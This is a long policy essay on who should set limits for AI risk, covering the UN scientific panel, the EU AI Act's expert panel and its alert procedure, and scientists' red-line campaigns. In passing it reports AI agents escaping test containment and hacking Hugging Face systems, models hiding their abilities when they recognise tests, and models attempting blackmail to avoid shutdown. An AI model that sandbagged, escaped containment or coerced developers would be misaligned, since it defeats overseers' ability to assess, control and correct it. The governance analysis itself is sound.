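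The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" new technology. Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that she also said the selection had not been transparent, and that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

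If governments avoided prescription so that every country would accept the panel, they failed to win over the United States, the country that mattered most. It has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters. The United States objected before the panel had published anything, mainly because the UN had taken up the subject at all, and more careful wording could not have resolved that objection. It also declined to back the second International AI Safety Report, which makes no policy recommendations either and is not a UN report.

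The wording may have had more influence on the other 117 countries. China, with 15% of that computing power, voted for the panel, as did Russia and America's European allies. It seems unlikely that all of them would have approved a body that could recommend limits on their own companies. But we can't tell from the vote, because nobody proposed such a body. Some governments might have supported one. Uruguay, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, called for "comprehensive international frameworks" on AI. Ukraine abstained over one member, a Russian expert whose links to a state-owned bank it considered a possible conflict of interest.

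The vote gives a panel little reason to expect that silence about limits will satisfy a government that rejects the panel itself. Recommending limits could still make a panel easier to attack. The American charge of regulation was unfair because the panel could not regulate or recommend anything, but it would have sounded much more plausible if the panel had just proposed a cap on AI capabilities.

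### What the Preliminary Report says about thresholds

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its Preliminary Report on 1 July, four months after its first meeting. The report recommends no threshold, but it describes who sets the existing ones, and that description is probably the report's best argument for having someone else set them.

Leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed risk thresholds. The panel writes that the developers set these thresholds themselves, "without standardized evaluation or external verification". The companies also design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. In the panel's view, assurance of safety therefore depends largely on the developers' goodwill.

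In April 2026, for example, developers had models that could find previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone undetected for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. They restricted the models to a select group of organisations so that defenders could repair their software first. This may well have been the right decision, but it meant that a few companies decided who could look first for flaws in software used all over the world.

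Most governments could not have checked that decision. The panel says most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries take no part in the major discussions on governing AI.

These findings support recommending a threshold, much as small countries' needs support the ICRP's dose limits. A country with no AI testers may have to decide whether to let its hospitals and banks use a new model. Its officials can read the developer's threshold and the developer's assurance that the model falls below it. A scientific report that describes the evidence as mixed gives them no basis for questioning that assurance. If a panel recommended a threshold and named a test, they could at least ask the developer for the result. Without a public recommendation, the country will in practice use the developer's threshold.

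The comparison with radiation fails because nobody can measure an AI model's abilities as reliably as a badge measures a radiographer's dose. The panel lists several reasons. Models may have memorised the answers to published tests, many tests are now too easy to distinguish a very capable model from an even better one, and some models can recognise a test and hide what they can do.

A hypothetical example shows how much the last problem matters. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models with no false alarms. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models detect the test and hide their abilities, the test catches only 45% of them, and the chance that a passing model is dangerous rises to about 6%. A government with a 3% cut-off should accept the pass in the first case but not in the second. To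 tell which case applies, it would need to know how often dangerous models hide their abilities during tests.

### What the panel does not know

Near the end of the report, the panel lists subjects on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". One is the risk that AI will help private groups develop and use biological agents, which is the danger behind the best-known capability threshold. Studies indicate that AI is lowering the expertise these groups need, but the panel considers the extent of the risk poorly understood. The panel says evidence on whether governance measures work in practice "remains thin". The list also covers economic growth, jobs, the environment, the AI supply chain and effects on individuals and society.

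A panel that recommended a biological threshold would therefore have to guess both how much danger a model adds and how much of that danger the threshold would remove. The ICRP could at least extrapolate from people who had received higher doses of radiation, but no comparable data exist for AI models and biological attacks.

The gaps in the evidence do not justify leaving the thresholds to companies. A developer deciding whether its model gives "meaningful" help to a novice faces the same poor evidence, and it has a product to sell. The gaps do rule out any claim that science has found the correct threshold, but a panel could still recommend one if it said the choice was provisional and cautious, as the ICRP did with its dose limits. Resolution 79/325 bars the UN panel from making even a provisional recommendation of this kind.

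The panel's list, which it offers only as examples, does not include loss of control. Elsewhere the panel writes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. This finding is more useful than most of the gaps to a government considering limits, because it concerns the safeguards rather than the size of the danger. Any threshold that permits a dangerous ability if "adequate safeguards" are in place depends on such safeguards existing.

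### Advice without recommendations

The Preliminary Report contains more advice than its mandate suggests, some of it fairly specific. In the chapter on human rights and democracy, the panel describes "the most urgent governance shift required" as a move from moderating content to regulating the systems that target and amplify it. It argues against banning all access to generative AI for minors, because a ban would cut them off from useful education and healthcare tools, and says that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems. It also says that "a balanced approach to AI governance" would include both binding laws and voluntary measures.

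The panel goes furthest in its passage on AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. It writes that agents are a change that "demands action", and it wants rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting to ensure that society does "not build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". Read literally, this is a red line much stricter than any developer has adopted, because it mentions neither a probability nor safeguards. The panel also warns that current trends "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", so the line could cover systems that companies are already building. The panel probably meant only that society should avoid catastrophes, but a campaigner could accurately quote the words as the position of the UN's scientific panel.

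The panel takes sides on one subject, the dispute over its own existence. It treats the UN as "the foremost global forum" for cross-border risks as large as those from AI, and later calls a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. The United States had told the General Assembly in February that governing AI was not the UN's business. US officials would therefore find both statements prescriptive, with some justification.

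Most of this advice concerns procedures and types of regulation, as in the International AI Safety Report, and apart from the loosely worded sentence about catastrophe, the panel never says how much risk is too much. Its advice is still bolder than the earlier report's. The panel also writes that most of the instruments governments need already exist, which is hard to reconcile with its admission that there is little evidence they work. Some government would surely have objected to these passages under the IPCC's approval process, but no government or UN office approves the panel's text. The members describe the report as a "broad consensus" and do not expect everyone to endorse every point, so it is unclear how many of the 40 support any one piece of advice.

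### Politics in a definition

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects instead to the report's definition of AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". He compares it with earlier definitions from the OECD and the European Union and finds that each version has moved designers and developers further from the systems they build. He concludes that "in an apparent bid to be neutral" the panel engages in the politics it was supposed to avoid, and he expects governments to copy its omission of the people who build AI into their policies.

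Salvaggio's title overstates the case. The panel names developers throughout the report and attributes much of the uncertainty about safety to the need to rely on their goodwill. Salvaggio himself praises a sentence that traces most harm to decisions about design and deployment. But he is right that a definition can steer policy, and this matters especially for limits. Defining AI as something that acts leads naturally to limits on what the system can do, while defining it as something that companies make and sell leads to limits on what companies may do, such as releasing a model before outsiders have tested it. The panel could reduce the problem by presenting both kinds of limit, without recommending either.

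### The brief on AI agents

The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. It responded to an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing escaped their restrictions and compromised some of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says on the web page for its brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that, "rather than issuing recommendations", it reviews approaches from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as possible options. The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it warns that stopping the agents it describes does not show that people will be able to control more capable ones.

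A panel can sometimes lead officials to a policy without recommending it. According to the brief, no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. If so, recognising them all requires organisations and countries to share incident reports. Most officials will draw that conclusion without the panel stating it, because hardly anyone objects to the goal of recognising the patterns. A finding about a capability threshold would not lead all governments to the same policy, because they would disagree about how much danger to accept.

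The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is less restrained in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), where it announces that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Panel member Qinghua Lu says in the release that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". Lu mentions incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards as practices to learn from, none of which is a limit on what AI may do.

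UN News, the UN's own news service, reported the same day that the panel had "called" for safeguards to be adapted. Its headline, which Global Issues reprinted, was *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Within a day, a brief without recommendations was being reported as a call for action because of one member's remark. In Copenhagen, politicians had similarly credited scientists with a temperature limit that the scientists never recommended. The panel has less reason to complain, because its own publicity supplied most of the material.

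The change of meaning was small and probably misled few readers about anything important. But it suggests that the panel has some of the drawbacks of giving advice without the benefits. Governments that dislike UN advice on AI can point to a headline, but there is no standard for a government to adopt if it wants to act on the advice.

### Who would choose the limit

The IPCC can refuse to choose a temperature limit because governments negotiate one under the climate convention. For the UN panel, the counterpart to that convention is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the resolution that set up the panel also created. Governments scheduled the Dialogue's first session for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva, less than a week after the Preliminary Report came out. The report was to be the session's scientific starting point. The Dialogue meets for at most two days a year, and the United Nations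 says it is "not a regulatory or enforcement body".

Earlier drafts of the resolution were more ambitious. The first revision provided for consultations on a declaration that the General Assembly would adopt. The third mentioned a resolution on AI governance, and the fourth mentioned "intergovernmental negotiations" on a declaration. The final text provides only for the chairs of the second Dialogue to hold consultations on "common understandings" about priorities. Governments therefore set up a panel that may not recommend limits and a forum that does not negotiate them, so nobody at the UN yet has the job of choosing the "if" in a conditional statement.

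Guterres has tried to change this. On 23 November 2026 he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. A Secretary-General can urge governments to act without damaging the panel's claim to neutrality, so it makes sense for the call to come from him. But his term ends on 31 December, and the framework will need somebody to say which risks are too large. Governments would have to propose the limits themselves, take them from the companies or ask experts for them.

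The panel's latest brief does not fill the gap. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a library entry from 20 November, summarises the brief's findings on how countries can benefit from AI, which include no recommendations. China had asked the panel in February to treat capacity-building as a core issue. One finding is relevant to risk limits. Users can bypass a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data, so a model that meets a limit when tested in English may fail it in another language. Countries could check this with test questions written with native speakers.

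The panel's next annual report is due before the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. If governments want the panel to recommend limits, the General Assembly can change the panel's terms of reference during its 82nd session, which opens that September, two months before Guterres's deadline.

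## The EU's AI scientific panel and its power to raise an alert

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, set up a scientific panel of independent experts to help enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces those rules. It can also send the office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a particular model, and officials must then evaluate the warning.

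The UN panel's mandate bars it from prescribing policy, whereas the EU's rules provide for "opinions or recommendations" from its scientific panel. EU lawmakers had already set a threshold, so the experts mostly help judge which models exceed it.

### The 10²⁵ presumption

The AI Act places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), these include assessing and reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and securing the model against cyberattack. A developer that meets these duties can still sell the model.

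Under Article 51, a model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A common approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

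Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Training one with 400 billion parameters on the same text takes 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is well above it.

Training compute is the closest thing AI has to the radiation dose recorded by a radiographer's badge. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and the figure doesn't depend on whether the model recognises a test. But developers calculate it themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports on an open letter from three civil society groups and their supporters, who want the EU to be able to verify the compute and test results that companies declare.

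Compute also measures the effort that went into a model, which is only loosely related to what the model can do. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a developer could match a 10²⁵ model with about an eighth of the compute, far below the threshold. The presumption can also cover models that pose no systemic risk, so Article 52 lets a developer argue that its model is an exception.

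To catch capable models below the line, the Commission can designate them individually, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the panel. Annex XIII lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- test results, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
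- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 businesses there have registered to use it
- the number of registered end-users

The annex does not weight the features it lists, so the Commission has to decide how much each one matters. A small model that can work alone for days and a mediocre one with millions of users could both qualify.

### Who can move the line

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress, such as more efficient algorithms or hardware, makes that necessary. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. It can update the criteria in Annex XIII the same way. The panel has no vote on these changes, but Article 68 tasks it with advising on how to classify models and evaluate their capabilities, so it could tell the Commission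 that the 10²⁵ threshold has become too high or too low.

Advice on a new compute threshold would come close to recommending a limit. Whether models trained with less compute now match the leading models is a factual question, but choosing a new threshold means weighing false alarms against missed dangers. The panel could leave that choice to the Commission by describing which models each possible threshold would cover.

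The definition of high-impact capabilities creates another difficulty because it compares models with each other. As the best models improve, an older one can stop qualifying even though it would help an attacker just as much as before. If the Commission raised the threshold only to keep up with the best models, it could exempt models as dangerous as those it used to regulate. The ICRP's dose limits don't have this problem, since they depend on the harm radiation does to a person.

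The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, but appears to have left these provisions unchanged. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibited practices and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, says the changes rolled back nothing already in force. The rules on general-purpose models, including the compute presumption, had applied since August 2025.

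### From suspicion to action

The detailed procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). An alert would go roughly like this:

1. A member starts it. Members can decide to prepare an alert at any time, without a request from the Commission. They receive fees only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so an alert on their own initiative is unpaid work.

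2. Members gather evidence. They can use published research, and three members can ask the chair to arrange a hearing. Getting confidential documents from a developer is harder. The request has to come from a rapporteur, an expert appointed to lead the task, with the backing of at least a third of the panel. The AI Office can refuse, but it has to give reasons.

3. The panel votes. An alert needs a simple majority of all members, which means 31 of the present 60.

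4. The panel sends the alert. Under *Article 90*, it must have "reason to suspect" either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions in Article 51. The alert has to give a contact at the developer, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, along with anything else the panel considers relevant.

5. The AI Office decides. It has two weeks to open measures or close the alert, though the clock does not start until it has all the information it asks for.

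6. The Commission may act. It first informs the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It can then demand documents, test the model, and if necessary require the developer to reduce the risk or take the model off the market. It can also designate the model as carrying systemic risk. Three panel members advise on the measures.

"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, which makes sense for a first step. A false alarm takes some of officials' time and may embarrass the developer a little. If that harm is a thousandth of the harm from missing a real danger, the panel should send an alert whenever the probability of danger is above about 0.1%. Withdrawing a useful product does far more harm than a false alarm, so the Commission should want much better evidence before taking that step. Dividing the process into stages lets the EU apply a different threshold to each one.

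The majority rule makes the panel less likely to raise an alert, because the evidence must convince at least 31 members. Twenty members can authorise a request for documents but cannot raise an alert. The Commission justified the rule by citing the possible consequences for the developer. That is reasonable for the later stages, but rather cautious for a warning that officials can close within two weeks.

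The AI Office can apparently close an alert without explanation. The regulation requires it to give reasons when it refuses a request for documents, but not when it closes an alert.

A panel with little evidence may find the second ground for an alert more useful than the first. Showing that a new model performs as well as the leading ones is easier than showing that it poses a "concrete identifiable risk" of helping with a biological attack. If the Commission then designates the model, the developer has to assess its risks and report serious incidents, which should produce some of the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues wanted process rules for much the same reason.

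### Sixty experts

The Commission announced the panel's members on 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). It chose them from applicants to an open call, for renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one country. Eleven of the current 60 members come from elsewhere, including two Americans and one Chinese researcher. Most members work in academia. According to the Commission, the members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, is also a member and can vote to alert a regulator.

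Panel members serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from anyone. They may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. On its face, the ban covers only an expert's own contracts, so if a developer pays the expert's employer to test models, the public would have to learn of it from the declaration.

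The rules are less strict about independence from the Commission, which selects the members, formally appoints the chair, decides who leads each task and provides the secretariat's staff. In August 2026 the AI Office named the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as its Lead Scientific Adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The same name is on the panel's list of members. An expert who holds both roles may give excellent advice in each, but may be less inclined to say that the AI Office has overlooked something.

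### The first meetings

The panel had held its first meeting by 2 August 2026, when enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission took its first regulatory step under the Act later that month, sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies. The requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

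On 9 October the panel held a special meeting to discuss the loss-of-control incidents. It also considered whether people can still monitor advanced models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Members then contributed questions to further requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked the companies to report every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since.

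The second regular meeting, on 23 November, was the first in person. AI Office staff reported on their first enforcement actions and where they needed scientific help. The experts spent the afternoon defining the scope of their initial work on subjects including model evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. The Commission's account, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, mentions no alert and no advice on the compute threshold.

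The absence of an alert is not surprising, because the incidents were already widely known and the Commission could question the companies without waiting for the panel. An alert would matter more if officials had missed a danger, or had noticed it but preferred not to confront a powerful company.

### Experts as arbiters

This narrow power avoids several problems that other panels have faced. The experts judge a model that already exists, so they can ask for tests and documents instead of forecasting what AI will do in 2030. They can say that something looks wrong without first agreeing on how much risk Europe should accept. They decide by majority, so no government can delete their finding the way delegates did in Berlin. A mistaken alert is also much easier to correct than a mistaken treaty limit.

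An alert concerns one model at a time, so it can miss dangers that arise from many models together. The International AI Safety Report's warning about marginal risk applies to alerts, since each release may add too little risk to justify one while the total keeps growing. A threshold that covers every model deals with this cumulative risk better.

It is also unclear how far the Act applies to models still in development. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes doubts about whether it covers models that escape during testing. According to an analysis summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, the Act addresses cyber risks from a model's initial training onwards and gives the AI Office some basis for oversight if the developer plans to release the model in the EU. If the Act does not cover models that escape during testing, the panel's alerts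 could come too late for the kind of incident that was the focus of its October meeting.

The political objection is that 31 unelected experts can put a company under suspicion. Almost any capable model poses some identifiable risk, and the Act does not specify how serious a risk must be to justify an alert, so in practice the members apply their own risk tolerance.

The Commission formally answers this objection by keeping the decision for itself, and a company can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. In practice, officials may rely heavily on the panel. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They would need some confidence to dismiss a warning from a majority of 60 specialists. The Commission can also hire panel members to test the model. It must check that this would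 not compromise their other work for the panel, but the regulation does not expressly stop someone who voted for an alert from advising on the measures that follow.

Still, the alert seems less worrying than the panel's advice on evaluation methods, because an alert names a model, gives reasons and leaves the decision to officials whom the European Parliament can question. The advice could have more influence. If the panel advises that a model which fails a certain test lacks a dangerous ability, officials may apply that advice to every developer without anyone noticing that the pass mark depends on a judgment about acceptable risk. The Commission has to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, but it can withhold them to protect trade secrets or the EU's "strategic interests", and outsiders would find it very hard to contest a pass mark they cannot see.

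## Scientists who call for red lines in their own name, and what advocacy does to trust

Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and belongs to the EU's. The report and the UN panel do not recommend limits on AI, but Bengio has repeatedly called for limits in his own name, and so have some of his colleagues. If such advocacy makes people trust scientists less, panels have a good reason to avoid it, and perhaps their leaders do too.

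### Five lines from Beijing

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China and the West. Twenty-four experts signed the IDAIS *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. The statement proposes five red lines for AI development, and the signatories expected to add more later. The newsletter AI Safety in China lists Bengio as a signatory, along with the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, and UK government officials.

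| Red line | No AI system should | What the signatories left open |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | Whether one approval can cover many copies |
| Power seeking | Act to "unduly" increase its power and influence | How much is undue |
| Weapons | "Substantially" help people design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons treaties | How much help is substantial |
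| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm | How large a loss is serious |
| Deception | Be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines | How a regulator would find out |

The red line on cyberattacks is much stricter than the one on power seeking, because it limits what a system is able to do rather than what it does. It would rule out a model that had never attacked anyone if tests showed that it could. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026 at least came close to crossing this line. Nobody can say whether they did, because the signatories never quantified "serious".

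They put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. A developer that cannot rule out the danger would have to stop, which amounts to a very low cut-off for raising the alarm. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found their rules strict enough.

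The scientists presented the lines to senior Chinese officials the next day. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but this is the organisers' account, and expressing enthusiasm did not commit the officials to anything. The group met again in Venice that September to work out how to enforce the lines. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes a plan for national AI safety authorities that would coordinate through emergency agreements. Fortune (2024) reported that the scientists also wanted a new international body in the long term.

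### A call for lines that names none

The next big statement had far more signatories but did not list any red lines. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) announced it on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. The statement asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* noted that many of them had also signed the IDAIS statement.

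The campaign says it does not focus on endorsing any specific red line, and that scientists and diplomats will have to work out the definitions together. Leaving the definitions open probably helped it attract people as different as OpenAI's chief scientist and a former president of Ireland. The 2 °C limit also succeeded partly because it was vague, although it did specify a number.

Global Call for AI Red Lines gives examples that vary a lot in precision. One would forbid governments to hand nuclear launch decisions to AI, a principle that the United States and China already accept and that is clear enough for a military commander to follow. Another would prohibit the uncontrolled release of systems that find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. This depends on the defenders as well as the model, so a model could cross the line because a software company cut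 its security staff and repaired flaws more slowly.

The organisers report that six workshops in five countries kept arriving at the same six areas of concern:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive hacking
- autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

They see this as a sign of potential convergence. It is some evidence of that, but people who attend a workshop on red lines have usually accepted the idea already. The list also doesn't specify how much help with weapons is too much.

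In October 2025, Bengio and Hinton also signed another statement that went further. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* quotes it as calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and strong public support. Somebody would have to announce that the consensus existed, and an assessment panel is the obvious candidate. It would then be doing more than informing governments, because its finding would meet one of the two conditions for lifting the ban.

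### Asking a scientific body to define the lines

The Global Call's organisers suggest that the UN panel publish a brief setting out the scientific consensus on "technically clear and verifiable red lines", with technical help from the OECD. Governments could then endorse some initial lines and negotiate a treaty. The timetable was unrealistic, because it had governments building on the brief at a summit in India in February 2026 and the panel did not meet until March. The panel's briefs since then have covered AI agents and capacity-building.

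The organisers also want an independent technical body, modelled on the IAEA, to develop standard audits and check that companies and countries comply. Their reasons are that companies have written their own definitions of critical capabilities, which someone needs to harmonise and strengthen, and that a company facing strict rules in one country could move to another. These are good arguments for having common lines and an independent body to check compliance, but they do not show that scientists should decide where the lines go.

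The UN panel could write such a brief only if the proposal is read as asking for findings rather than recommendations. Its mandate bars it from listing lines that governments ought to adopt, but it could report a finding such as "if governments ban self-replication, these tests would detect it this often". Such a finding would probably be more useful than most of what the panel has published about limits. The panel still could not cover autonomous weapons or nuclear command, because military AI is outside its remit.

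### Officials after the summer of 2026

In a speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked the countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains to come together, "at a minimum", around agreed red lines. Türk (2026), in *HRC63*, said AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, "is AI that is too powerful". He also wanted independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry, and said he would write to AI companies.

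Both of his examples had happened in some form. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, links the first to the Hugging Face incident and the second to published tests in which models from more than one developer attempted something like blackmail. Türk's office also cited the Hugging Face incident as a sign that AI capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards (Citizen Digital, 2026).

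The examples define "too powerful" only roughly. A model that threatens its developers in a test has shown a bad disposition rather than how powerful it is, since a fairly weak model could do the same and a very capable one might behave perfectly. An escape does show that a system was too powerful for its container, but only after it has got out. But Türk was making a political appeal and did not present the line as a scientific finding.

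A month later, on 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter on AI systems capable of cyberattacks. Hinton and Bengio were among them, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The signatories asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, arguing that voluntary commitments were not enough. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, adds that they wanted developers to report every containment failure and the body to eventually publish the reports so that others could learn from them.

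The letter's main rule is that developers should at first isolate advanced models from outside networks. An inspector can check this far more easily than whether a system has "unduly" gained influence. The rule also appeals to people who disagree about the larger danger. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who did not sign, blames the recent incidents mainly on engineering failures, but containment standards are a sensible response to those too.

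Scientists and engineers inside the companies have been vaguer. In a July 2026 letter, according to Fortune (2026), AI company staff asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not say what pace would be too fast.

Officials have responded differently. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested an international "technology stability board" to regulate testing and the release of models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI. In September the White House had signed up six large companies to voluntary measures with no formal enforcement. The Global Call set a deadline of the end of 2026 for international red lines, and governments have not yet agreed on any of the kind it wants.

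### The same names on panels and petitions

Bengio signed the Beijing statement, the Global Call and the October 2026 letter. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel laureate who co-chairs the UN panel with him, signed the Global Call. So did Sören Mindermann, the scientific lead of the International AI Safety Report, and two former members of the IPCC's leadership, Jean Jouzel and Riccardo Valentini.

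Only two of the roughly 65 signatories whom the campaign features by name, Bengio and Ressa, appear in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, a list of all 40. Both are senior figures. The other 38 include employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce, who may have their own leanings.

The Global Call began about five months before the General Assembly appointed the panel, so governments could have known both people's views. The 117 countries that voted for the members evidently did not consider those views disqualifying, and the panel then elected both as co-chairs. Bengio signed the October letter, by contrast, while he was co-chair, three weeks after the panel had published a brief that covered the same incidents and made no recommendations.

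Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that panel members serve in a personal capacity. They therefore do not represent their employers or governments, but this doesn't settle whether a co-chair can campaign on a question the panel is assessing.

### What experiments show about advocacy

John Kotcher and colleagues ran the best-known experiment in 2014 and published it in 2017. They asked 1,235 Americans to read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and a single Facebook post by him. The post came in six versions. In the mildest he discussed recent evidence, and in others he weighed up several policies, urged action in general or argued for a specific measure. One of the researchers, writing in The Conversation, reported that Wilson's credibility did not noticeably fall when he called for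 cuts in emissions from coal plants. It fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Trust in the wider scientific community also held up.

Kotcher told The Scientist that climate scientists therefore have "considerable latitude" to advocate (*The Science of Science Advocacy*). *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned colleagues against taking them as permission to advocate.

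The caution is reasonable. If the researchers divided the sample evenly, each version had about 206 readers, and the difference between two such groups has a standard error of about 0.1 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread. With that margin of error, the experiment would usually have missed a drop of 0.15 standard deviations. The post was also very mild, and participants rated every version as more scientific than political.

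The most worrying result is from *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023). In the summer of 2021, Zhang recruited 4,260 Americans online. Half read that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. The table gives the effect of reading about the endorsement, in standard deviations.

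| Belief | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |

The first two losses are very large for a short message, and they also changed behaviour. When Zhang offered articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants, 37% of Trump supporters in the comparison group asked for one from *Nature*, compared with about 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. The endorsement barely changed opinions of Biden or Trump, so *Nature* lost trust and gained almost nothing. Trust in scientists who had endorsed nobody also fell, but by much less.

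A newer experiment suggests the opposite. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) gave 996 Dutch adults a text by a fictional professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. In one version, the professor only answered the question, as Pielke's science arbiter would. In the other, he told readers to get rid of their tiles and said he had done so at home, which made him an issue advocate. Readers found the advocate slightly more credible, mostly because he seemed to care more. The gain was tiny, with all average scores between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7.

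Few people object to garden plants, as the researchers more or less acknowledge, but they still found a small polarising effect. Readers who were worried about climate change trusted the advocate more than the neutral professor, while those who were not worried trusted the advocate less. Advocacy also did not make readers feel more inclined to change their gardens.

These results are fairly consistent. Audiences seem to tolerate a scientist who recommends something they don't mind, and to trust one less who recommends something they dislike or takes a side in an election. Recommending a cap on AI capabilities would be closer to recommending nuclear power than to recommending garden plants. Some governments and companies would hate the cap, and they are the ones a panel most needs to persuade.

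### Surprise, and stated values

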